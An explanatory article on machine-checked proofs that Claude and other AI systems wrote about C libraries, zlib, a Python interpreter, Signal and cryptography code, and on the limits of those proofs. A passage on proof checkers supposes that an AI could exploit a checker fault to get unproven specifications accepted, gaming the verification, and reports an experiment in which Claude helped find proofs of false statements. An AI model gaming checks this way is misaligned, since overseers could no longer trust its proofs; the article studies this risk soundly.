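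A dynamically linked program loads its libraries when it starts, so they may not be the versions it was compiled with. Suppose a program reserves 48 bytes for a record because that was the record's size in the version it was compiled with. If a newer version of the library fills in 56 bytes, the library writes 8 bytes past the end of the record. Neither the program nor the library has a bug if the two are compiled together. zlib guards against this problem by having the program pass its expected version and record size when it starts compressing or decompressing. The theorems do not address the problem because a statically linked program cannot have it after it is built.

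The theorem assumes the memory budget of a program that has just started, and it covers only one input. A server that handles thousands of inputs before it restarts has less free memory and may carry data over from one input to the next. If a library had a table with room for 1,000 names and each document added one, the 1,001st document would overflow it, and a test that reads one document per run could never trigger the overflow.

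The model also assumes that hardware works correctly. If a program stores 200 and a memory fault flips bit 30, the program reads back 1,073,742,024. A loop that uses this number as its limit can then run far past the end of a buffer. Memory with error correction repairs most such faults. Processors can also have design faults. In 2024, researchers at the German security centre CISPA disclosed GhostWrite, a flaw in a commercial RISC-V processor that let an ordinary program write to any part of the computer's physical memory. On that processor, a malicious program could corrupt a proved program's memory.

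### Who checked the machine model

Theorem wrote the RISC-V and Linux models, which are part of the trusted base, along with the specification and Rocq's kernel. Neither OpenNET nor EconoTimes names anyone who reviewed or tested the models, or describes how they did so. This gap is significant because the kernel cannot detect a mistake in a model.

The RISC-V instruction `lw` loads four bytes as a signed number, so four bytes with every bit set give −1. If a model of the processor treated those bytes as unsigned, the result would be 4,294,967,295. Claude could then prove that a number loaded this way is never negative, and the kernel would accept the proof. A real processor could still load −1, and the program might use it as a table index.

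Testing should find this mistake quickly. A tester can run each instruction in the model and on a real processor with the same random values, and the mistake would appear about half the time. RISC-V International, which maintains the instruction set, publishes an official formal model. If somebody proved that Theorem's model agrees with it, readers would only have to trust a model that many other people use.

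Linux is harder to check because it has no official formal model, and the results of its system calls can depend on files, settings and other programs. However, a test that passes a block of bytes to a parser needs only a few of Linux's several hundred system calls. A reviewer could read the rules for those calls and compare them with Linux's documentation and source code.

An error in the model could also make the theorems vacuously true. If no run could start, every statement about all runs would be true, including the statement that they end normally. Running the model on an ordinary file would expose this error. Tolmach and Klaus point out that formal models can serve as working references for fuzzing and regression tests, and the same tests can find mistakes in the model.

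### Proofs of false statements in Rocq and Lean

A proof is only as reliable as the checker that accepted it. Kleppmann (2025) argued in *Prediction* that it does not matter if an AI writes nonsense, because the checker will reject it. He described the checker as a small, verified piece of code that makes it "virtually impossible" to get an invalid proof accepted.

This is harder to maintain given an experiment Tristan Stérin reported in 2026, in which Claude helped find proofs of false statements in both Rocq and Lean. Rocq's developers have since fixed the faults in their system. Kleppmann's description also somewhat overstated the case for Rocq, whose usual kernel is ordinary code that has not itself been proved correct. A separate project, MetaRocq, has verified a checker for much of Rocq's language.

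If a proof checker accepts one false statement, anyone who knows about it can use it to get any other claim accepted, because anything follows from a contradiction. If Rocq accepted a proof that 0 = 1, a few more lines would prove that a program never crashes, even one that crashes every time.

If a proof about one of the 123 libraries relied on such a fault, Claude either found the fault by accident or found it while looking for any way to get a difficult proof accepted. An accident seems unlikely, because faults in mature checkers usually involve odd combinations of features. Stérin's experiment makes the second possibility more worrying, because it shows that Claude can help find such faults when asked.

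The results suggest that Claude did not do this on any large scale. With a working proof of a false statement, it could have proved every specification without changing any code. Instead, it found hundreds of bugs and left some specifications unproved. This is good evidence about the project as a whole, but an individual proof could still contain a faulty step.

A fault in a checker is easier to deal with than a mistake in a specification, because people can recheck the same proof with a corrected version of the checker. If the proof depended on a fault that Rocq's developers have since fixed, the corrected version should reject it. Outsiders can recheck the proofs that Anthropic publishes. For the others, they would need Anthropic or Theorem to report which version of Rocq accepted them.

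Using several checkers written by different people is a stronger safeguard. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) describes such a check of a proof announced on 20 November 2026. Lean's own kernel accepted all 175,187 modules, and two independently written kernels, nanoda and con-leche, accepted the full proof. The nanoda check took less than 28 minutes. Faulty checking could make the result wrong only if all three kernels accepted an invalid proof.

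The con-leche kernel also confirmed that the five main theorems matched statements published separately, which guards against a correct proof of the wrong theorem. Rocq comes with a second checking program, but it shares much of the kernel's code and could have the same faults. Running an independent Rocq checker would therefore be more useful than rerunning the existing one.

A mistake in a machine model is probably a greater risk than a fault in Rocq's kernel. Many people have used and examined the kernel for decades, while the models are new. Also, only an unusual proof would depend on a kernel fault, but a proof written in good faith can rely on a wrong rule in a model without anyone noticing.

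### Most users have x86 or ARM computers

Even if the models are perfect, they describe a computer that few users of these libraries have. Anthropic and Theorem acknowledge this and add, in a passage Leip quotes, that most people "dynamically link them against glibc". An ordinary installation therefore differs in its processor, its C library and the way its code is linked.

The most important practical objection to the result is that the proofs cover the libraries on RISC-V with musl, when proofs about the programs people run would have helped the libraries' users more. RISC-V with musl was chosen largely to simplify the work, which is defensible for a first attempt on this scale. RISC-V's base instruction set has only about 50 instructions, while x86 has around a thousand, many of them in several forms.

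Claude has also written a formal model of x86, which it used in the separate proof about the Linux kernel's zlib code. When run one instruction at a time, the model reportedly gets as far as starting Ubuntu's user programs. This is a demanding test because a computer must execute a great many instructions correctly to get that far, and a mistake in how the model defines a common instruction would probably stop it.

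Starting an operating system on the model is only a test and, like fuzzing, it tries very few of the possible inputs. An instruction that multiplies two 64-bit numbers has 2¹²⁸ possible pairs of inputs, and some instructions may not run at all. Claude's work on the model reportedly exposed errors in reference documents. A model copied from a manual would repeat the manual's errors, so somebody also has to compare the model with real processors.

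The x86 model does not extend the 239 theorems to x86. Claude would have to redo each program's proof for the x86 instruction set, although it could reuse the main ideas, such as cJSON's nesting limit and the height bound for red-black trees, which are the same on every processor. It would have to write new descriptions of the registers and memory at each instruction.

### The Zellic and V12 proof for x86 and glibc

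Zellic and V12, the two companies behind the separate x86 project, published a proof on 30 October 2026 that covers both x86 and glibc. Leip believes it is the first published machine-checked proof about a complete Linux process running a statically linked x86 program with glibc. The proof covers the process from the system call that starts it to the one that ends it, including its heap use, input and output.

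Much of the difficulty comes from what happens before `main`. musl does little at that stage, but glibc sets up separate storage for each thread, even if the program has only one, and chooses versions of common functions to suit the processor. For example, it may choose a version of `strcmp` that uses AVX-512, x86 instructions that can process many bytes at once.

glibc's startup code calls `strcmp` itself, so the proof had to deal with this version before it reached the program's own code. Comparing many bytes at once is fast, but it creates special cases. The text may end partway through a group, and reading the whole group may run into a memory page that the program does not have. If a function reads 32 bytes at a time and pages are 4,096 bytes long, any read that starts after position 4,064 crosses into the next page. The function must therefore treat text near the end of a page differently.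 The glibc version has 12 places where it can return, and the proof has to show that the program can safely continue from each one it can reach. The musl version on RISC-V has one.

Besides assuming that Linux never refuses a request for memory, the theorem has several conditions that an ordinary user might not meet:

- The processor must match the one in the project's development machine. On another processor, glibc might choose different functions, which the proof does not cover.
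- Linux must supply either no vDSO or the exact one on the project's test system. The vDSO is a small piece of code that Linux adds to a process so that it can do things like read the clock without a system call.
- The user must not have set any glibc tunables, which are settings that change how glibc behaves, for instance when it allocates memory.
- Nothing outside the process may interfere with it, as a debugger could by changing its memory.

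The model also covers only single-threaded, statically linked programs that Linux loads at a fixed address. Most Linux distributions now build programs that can load at a random address, which makes attacks harder. A proof about such a program has to hold for every address Linux might choose.

Zellic and V12 have shown that x86 and glibc are manageable, but not yet at the scale of 123 libraries. So far they have published a research preview with proofs about a few binaries. They intend to reuse much of the work, so later proofs should take less effort. For ARM, Chaudhuri and colleagues have shown that AI can prove deep properties of unmodified machine code in Signal's library.

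The proofs do not yet cover dynamic linking. A proof could include the loader, the program that finds each library, places it in memory and fills in the addresses of its functions. It would also have to specify the exact version of every library. When a distribution updated glibc, somebody would have to recheck the proofs for every program that uses it.

### What a RISC-V proof says about an ordinary PC

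Suppose an application on an x86 PC running Debian uses one of the proved libraries in the same way as the fuzz test. If the PC has the version of the library that Claude proved, the PC's build and the proved build share most of their source code. The theorem is then strong evidence that the library's own C code has no ordinary buffer overflow or endless nesting that the test could reach.

The theorem is much weaker evidence about code that behaves differently on x86, such as the number conversion described earlier. It is no evidence about glibc, handwritten x86 code or data races, because the proved program included none of these. The x86 installation is also not "verified" in the strict sense, since no theorem covers it.

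The proof can still help someone who finds a crash on the PC narrow down the cause. If the theorem covers the input and the way the library was called, and the trusted base is correct, the same input cannot crash the RISC-V program. The cause must then be a difference between the PC and RISC-V setups, such as the compiler, the C library or an assumption about the processor.

Developers can also look for such differences before anything crashes by running both builds on the same inputs and comparing the results. If the results match on millions of inputs, the proof is stronger evidence about the x86 build. But testing adds confidence only for the kinds of input the developers tried.

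A user who needs the theorem itself to apply could run the proved RISC-V program on the PC in an emulator, a program that imitates another processor. This would be much slower, and the emulator would become part of the trusted base. For a small program that opens suspicious files, the loss of speed might be acceptable.

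## What the no-crash property leaves out, and stronger specifications

Even on a computer that matches the model exactly, a program can satisfy the no-crash theorem and still be insecure, because many security failures end in a normal exit.

### Security failures without a crash

The simplest such failure is wrong output. If a library that checks digital signatures accepts a forged one, a computer may install an attacker's software even though no program has crashed. A server can also skip a permission check and send one customer's bank statement to another. This involves no memory error, because the server needs access to both customers' files anyway.

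A program can leak a secret through its ordinary output, for instance by copying a password into a log file, or through the time it takes to run. Suppose a server compares a visitor's guess with a secret 16-byte code, one byte at a time, and stops at the first difference. A guess with the right first byte takes slightly longer to reject. An attacker who can measure the delay needs at most 256 guesses for each byte, or 4,096 in total, to find the code among 2¹²⁸ possibilities.

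Here is an invented parser that satisfies the no-crash property and is still insecure. It reads requests for access such as `user=anna;role=7`, where role 0 belongs to administrators:

1. The server refuses any request in which the text of the role is "0".
2. The parser rejects requests longer than 100 bytes and requests that don't have exactly one name and one role.
3. It converts the role's digits to a number and stores the lowest eight bits of the result in a single byte.

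Anna asks for role 256. The text is not "0", so the server lets the request through. The parser keeps only the lowest eight bits of 256, which are all zero, so it stores 0 and Anna becomes an administrator. Every read and write stays inside its buffer, the conversion is legal in C, and the parser always finishes quickly. Claude could prove the no-crash theorem for this program as written.

A specification that mentions the result would expose the bug. If the role's digits are *d*₁ to *d*ₖ, it could require that, whenever the parser accepts a request:

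role = *d*₁ · 10ᵏ⁻¹ + *d*₂ · 10ᵏ⁻² + … + *d*ₖ

This is false for 256, so it can't be proved. However, someone first has to state that the stored role should equal the written one, which is obvious here but often isn't in real software.

### How logic bugs escape crash-based detection

Software has a logic bug when it breaks one of the implicit rules about how it should work, according to Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026). In software testing, an oracle is a way to tell whether a run went wrong. A crash is a general-purpose oracle because it signals a fault in almost any program. Logic bugs rarely cause crashes, so a tester needs a separate check for each rule.

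The study tested four ways of using AI models to find such bugs:

- In agentic code review, the model reads the source code and looks for faults.
- In an informal correctness proof, the model tries to argue that the program is correct, and each point where the argument fails suggests a bug. No proof checker is involved, unlike in the work on the 123 libraries.
- Symbolic execution runs the program with symbols in place of definite values and works out which values would lead to a violation.
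- In the fuzzing method, the model writes checks and a fuzzer looks for inputs that make them fail.

The benchmark consisted of 21 logic bugs that developers had already fixed in the database SQLite, the compression libraries zstd and brotli, and the image library image-png. Antipov (2026) reports in *Linux, к твоему контролёру есть вопросы* that the researchers ran each method three times on each bug. Fuzzing found one bug. When the researchers told the model Mythos 5 which rule the code broke, informal proofs found all 21 bugs, code review found 20 and symbolic execution found 13.

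The fuzzing result suggests that adding the right check is often not enough, because the fuzzer must also find an input that makes the check fail. A proof could help because the no-crash theorem would cover the same check on every allowed input if somebody put it into a fuzz test as an assertion. But fuzzing may have done badly partly because the model wrote poor checks. The benchmark may also contain few bugs that fuzzing finds easily, since developers who fuzz their code regularly would have fixed many of those early.

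Without being told the rule, the model found far fewer bugs: 11 by code review and eight by proof. Knowing the rule raised the number found by proof to 21, which supports the view that choosing what to prove is a large part of the difficulty. The help was unusually good, though, because the researchers already knew about each bug and could name the one rule that mattered. Someone writing a specification for a new library has to choose among many rules without knowing which ones the code breaks.

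Newer models find more of the bugs without help. Antipov reports that Sonnet 4.5 found one of the 21, Opus 5.5 found 13 and Mythos 5.2 found 15. Newer models have memorized some of the old bugs, which may explain some of this improvement. The benchmark is also small, so the gap between 11 and eight is weak evidence of which method is better in general.

The runs also found 316 bugs outside the benchmark, which makes Claude's memory a less convincing explanation for the whole result. Developers already knew about or had fixed 189 of them, and Anthropic is reporting the other 127 (Faisal, 2026, *Claude Found a Seven-Year Bug in the Rust Compiler*).

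Separate searches of current software found serious bugs. One in macOS let any local user change the owner of system files and so take full control of the computer. Apple's newer hardware memory protections don't stop this attack because it doesn't corrupt memory. Another bug, in Caliptra, an open-source security component for chips, let an attacker replace the firmware after the chip had checked it but before the chip loaded it.

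The Linux kernel's eBPF verifier had more than a hundred bugs. eBPF lets users run small programs inside the kernel, and the verifier is supposed to reject dangerous ones. One bug, present since 2020, involved a rule that a certain pointer is never null, which the verifier wrongly applied to 32-bit comparisons. A 64-bit address such as 4,294,967,296 is not zero, but its lower 32 bits are, so a comparison the verifier treated as impossible could succeed. The verifier then accepted a program with a dangerous memory read, which a local user could exploit to gain greater privileges.

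A proof that the verifier never crashes would not have found this bug, because the verifier runs normally but accepts a program it should reject. The damage happens later, in that program.

Logic bugs also take more human work to confirm than crashes do. Nicholas Carlini, an Anthropic researcher who is not a Rust expert, asked Rust developers to check an example of a suspected bug in the Rust compiler before he filed it. Faisal reports that more candidates are waiting for such checks.

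### The Linux kernel's zlib code and the compression standard

The stronger proofs described below are not part of the 123-library set. The closest one comes from the same project. OpenNET reports that Claude proved the Linux kernel's zlib code conforms to RFC 1950, the published standard for the zlib format. This proof used Claude's x86 model.

RFC 1950 describes a compressed stream as a two-byte header followed by the compressed data and a checksum. The header, read as one number, must be a multiple of 31. For example, the common header bytes 120 and 156 give 120 × 256 + 156 = 30,876, which is 31 × 996. RFC 1950 refers to a second standard, RFC 1951, for the compressed data.

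A formal version turns this description into a relation. Let *Z*(*x*, *y*) mean that *x* is a valid zlib stream for the data *y*. A compressor *c* and a decompressor *u* then conform to the standard if, for all *x* and *y*:

*Z*(*c*(*y*), *y*)

*Z*(*x*, *y*) ⟹ *u*(*x*) = *y*

The decompressor should also report an error when *x* is not a valid stream for any data. OpenNET does not specify whether Claude's proof covers compression, decompression or both.

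Together, the two statements imply the round trip that zlib's own fuzz test checks, but the round trip does not imply both statements. A compressor and decompressor that both added 1 to every header byte would still work with each other, but they would violate the standard, and no other program could read their files.

The checksum, called Adler-32, is a good example of what a specification of the result can catch. It uses two sums over the bytes *x*₁ to *x*ₙ of the uncompressed data:

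*a*ᵢ = (1 + *x*₁ + … + *x*ᵢ) mod 65,521

*b* = (*a*₁ + *a*₂ + … + *a*ₙ) mod 65,521

The checksum is 65,536 · *b* + *a*ₙ. For the text "abc", whose bytes are 97, 98 and 99, the first sum takes the values 98, 196 and 295, so *b* is 589.

Taking a remainder after every byte is slow, so zlib lets the sums grow and takes the remainder only once every 5,552 bytes. This number comes from the largest value that the second sum can reach after *n* bytes:

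255 · *n*(*n* + 1)/2 + 65,520 · (*n* + 1)

For *n* = 5,552 this is 4,294,690,200, which just fits in a 32-bit counter, but for *n* = 5,553 it is 4,296,171,735, which is too large. A programmer who wrote 5,553 by mistake and used 32-bit counters would get a wrong checksum only if both sums were near their maximum and thousands of bytes in a row were almost all 255. A fuzzer would be very unlikely to produce that case, and the program wouldn't crash if it did, because C lets the counter wrap around. The no-crash theorem could therefore be true of this code, but a theorem that the code conforms to the standard would be false, because the standard's formula has no such limit.

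The Linux kernel can use zlib to compress stored files, so a decompressor that returned the wrong bytes could damage a file without warning. A complete specification must require correct output and prohibit changes to unrelated memory. Otherwise it would allow a function that returned the right bytes but overwrote other kernel memory.

Conformity does not cover everything a user might want either. A decompression bomb can be a valid file, and a conforming decompressor has to expand it unless the caller sets a limit.

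### A Python interpreter and a specification without a standard

Python was harder to specify than zlib. Andrews and Zhang explain that the language has no precise written definition, and that "Python" in practice means whatever CPython does. The Python manual covers normal use but gives little detail on odd cases, such as an object that changes a dictionary while being looked up in it.

Anthropic and Theorem's project therefore used CPython's behaviour as the standard for a new interpreter, written in Rust, that runs a subset of Python. The project used Verus, a tool for verifying Rust programs, to prove that the interpreter follows a formal description of that behaviour. A programmer writes the required conditions next to the Rust code, and Verus tries to prove that the code meets them.

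OpenNET reports that the project checked that description against CPython by running more than 1.7 million randomly generated Python programs in both interpreters. The results agreed for 99.95% of them. The remaining 0.05%, roughly 850 programs, involved known edge cases.

These runs test the specification as well as the interpreter. Let *I*(*p*), *S*(*p*) and *C*(*p*) be the results of program *p* in the new interpreter, in the specification and in CPython. The proof establishes *I*(*p*) = *S*(*p*) for every program in the subset. If a test finds that *I*(*p*) = *C*(*p*), then *S*(*p*) = *C*(*p*), so the specification was right about that program. If the results differ, the specification must differ from CPython, because the proof rules out a fault in the interpreter's Rust code.

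Random testing gives only statistical support for the specification. If a difference affected one random program in 570,000, a run of 1.7 million programs would have about a 95% chance of including at least one affected program. Rarer differences could easily go undetected. The figure also depends on how the project generated the programs, because random programs may seldom combine features the way people do.

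If the interpreter itself has a bug that affects one program in 100 million, 1.7 million random tests would miss it about 98% of the time, but a proof has to cover it however rare it is.

The proof protects against mistakes in the interpreter, and the random programs protect against mistakes in the specification, though less completely. If the specification and the interpreter both gave the same wrong result for dividing negative numbers, the proof would succeed, and only a comparison with CPython would reveal the error.

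Another drawback of using an existing program as the standard is that the program also has bugs. Andrews and Zhang's separate work on CPython produced 418 bug reports, about 55 of them for faults that let ordinary Python code crash the interpreter or corrupt memory. A specification that copied CPython exactly would have to treat these bugs as correct behaviour. Somebody therefore has to decide which behaviour to copy, and restricting the work to a subset of the language makes that easier.

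The Verus proof is also about Rust source code, so it depends on the Rust compiler being correct. Claude's search for logic bugs found several dozen cases where that compiler broke its own safety rules. In one, a five-line program reads freed memory even though it is written in safe Rust, which should prevent this. The fault had been in the compiler since 2019. Most ordinary programs don't contain such an odd construction, so it probably doesn't affect the interpreter. The proofs about the 123 libraries don't depend on the compiler being correct, because they are about compiled code.

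### Signal's library and properties that people had to choose

For a messaging program, agreement with a standard format is not enough, because users care about what an attacker can learn. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Code, announced on 10 November 2026, addressed this for libsignal, the main library of the messaging app Signal. Chaudhuri and colleagues describe proofs of four properties:

- **Handshake secrecy:** an attacker cannot learn the keys that two people agree on when they start a conversation.
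- **Authentication:** an attacker cannot pose as one of them.
- **Forward secrecy:** an attacker who steals the current keys still cannot read earlier messages.
- **Post-compromise security:** after such a theft, the conversation can become secure again.

Forward secrecy shows why these properties need their own specification. In a simplified version, each message uses a new key, which the program calculates from the previous one with a function *H* that is easy to compute but impractical to reverse:

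*k*ᵢ₊₁ = *H*(*k*ᵢ)

The program then erases *k*ᵢ. Someone who steals *k*ᵢ₊₁ can calculate all the later keys in this chain but none of the earlier ones. If the program failed to erase the old keys, every message would still arrive and decrypt correctly, and nothing would crash. The mistake would matter only if someone copied the phone's memory. Post-compromise security also requires the two sides to regularly mix new random values into their keys, so that stolen keys stop working.

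The specification must therefore describe the attacker as well as the program, including which messages the attacker can read or change and when it can steal keys. A fuzz test contains none of this information, so people had to guide the AI agent that wrote DeepMind's specifications.

These specifications depended on human judgement at many more points than those for the 123 libraries did. The roughly 26,000 trusted lines include the model of the ARM processor as well as the security properties, so a reviewer needs to understand both cryptography and machine code to check them properly. DeepMind gives two different figures for the length of the proofs, about 6.5 million lines in the paper and "over three million" in *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026).

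The guarantees are strong, but they cover a test program for one-to-one sessions and messages, not all of libsignal, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026). The theorems for the 123 libraries are similarly limited, since each covers one way of calling the code. The Signal proofs also leave out group chats, the Android and iOS apps, key generation and side-channel attacks, according to VPNLab's *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code* (2026).

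Leaving out key generation is a significant limit because all four properties depend on keys that an attacker cannot guess. If a faulty phone could produce only 2³² (about 4.3 billion) different keys, an attacker could try them all, however well the rest of the library worked. Code that satisfies these proofs could also leak information through side channels, which are indirect sources of information such as the time an operation takes.

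Claude found hundreds of bugs while working on the 123 libraries, whereas DeepMind found no new flaws in the code its Signal proof covered, probably because libsignal was developed carefully. The lack of new flaws doesn't make the proof less valuable, since Signal's users wanted to know whether the promised protections hold.

### Specifications for timing

A timing leak is invisible in any single run. The server in the earlier example takes a certain time to reject a guess, and that time means nothing until someone compares it with the time for another guess. The specification therefore has to compare two runs. Let leak(*p*, *s*) be the list of branches taken and memory addresses used when the program runs with public input *p* and secret *s*. A common definition of constant-time code requires, for every *p* and all secrets *s*₁ and *s*₂ of the same length:

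leak(*p*, *s*₁) = leak(*p*, *s*₂)

The server's comparison fails this test because when it stops depends on the secret. A constant-time version compares all 16 bytes every time, records whether any differed, and checks that record only at the end.

The no-crash property cannot express this requirement because it applies to each run separately. A test could call a library twice with different secrets and assert that the outputs are equal, which would let the no-crash property cover some secrecy requirements. But a program doesn't normally record its own branches and memory accesses, so an assertion cannot compare them.

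Verified Garbage (2026), an experimental cryptography library announced on 28 November, has proofs of this stronger kind. AI models wrote its algorithms directly in assembly language, the readable form of machine instructions, and proved in Lean that each algorithm gives the right result and runs in constant time. Working in assembly helps because a compiler can turn a constant-time comparison into one that stops early.

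The library covers every algorithm that the widely used Python package pyca/cryptography uses, on six families of processors. AI models also wrote the specifications of the algorithms and processors, which people then reviewed. These specifications are a weaker starting point than a test that existed before the proof, because a model could make the same mistake in both the specification and the code. For standard algorithms, though, reviewers can compare the specification with a published document and run it on published examples.

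The constant-time proofs also depend on the processor model. On some processors, an instruction such as division takes longer for some numbers than for others. If the definition of a leak includes only branches and memory addresses, a program can be proved constant-time even though its division times depend on the secret. Someone who knows the hardware has to decide which instructions are safe.

Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* describes a similar division of work for SymCrypt, the cryptographic library that Windows uses. People review the formal versions of the standards and the main properties, while AI agents write the proofs and the intermediate properties. The first release includes complete proofs for the Rust code of two algorithms, ML-KEM and SHA-3, which test versions of Windows already use.

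### How much work it takes to state each property

The table compares the no-crash property with the stronger specifications. The last column is a rough estimate based on what people had to write or review.

| Property | Source of the specification | What it rules out | Human effort to state it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No crash, for 239 entry points in 123 libraries | Existing fuzz tests and one general property | Crashes, detectable memory errors and failed assertions | Low for each library, because the conversion is automatic |
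| Conformity to the zlib standard, for the Linux kernel's code | RFC 1950 | Output that the standard does not allow | Moderate: translating a published standard |
| Agreement with a description of Python, for the Rust interpreter | CPython's behaviour | Results that differ from the description, for any program in the subset | High: describing part of a language and testing the description |
| Secrecy and authentication, for part of Signal's library | An AI agent that people guided | The specified attacks on one-to-one conversations | High: choosing the properties and the attacker's abilities |
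| Correct results and constant time, for Verified Garbage | AI-written specifications that people reviewed | Wrong results, and timing leaks that the model can represent | Moderate for each algorithm, plus models of six processor families |

The effort depends less on how strong the property is than on whether someone has already written down what the software should do. Conforming to the zlib standard is a much stronger requirement than not crashing, but the standard settled most of the difficult questions in the 1990s. For Signal, people had to decide how to state each promise and which attacks to include.

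Several of the 123 libraries could therefore get stronger specifications with fairly little work. JSON and XML both have published standards, so Claude could try to prove that cJSON and libexpat read documents as those standards require. As Tolmach and Klaus would point out, somebody would still have to check the formal version of the standard. Specifying a library such as cpp-httplib would require more decisions, because its users also care about behavior that web standards leave to each program, such as how long to wait for a slow client and how large a request to accept.
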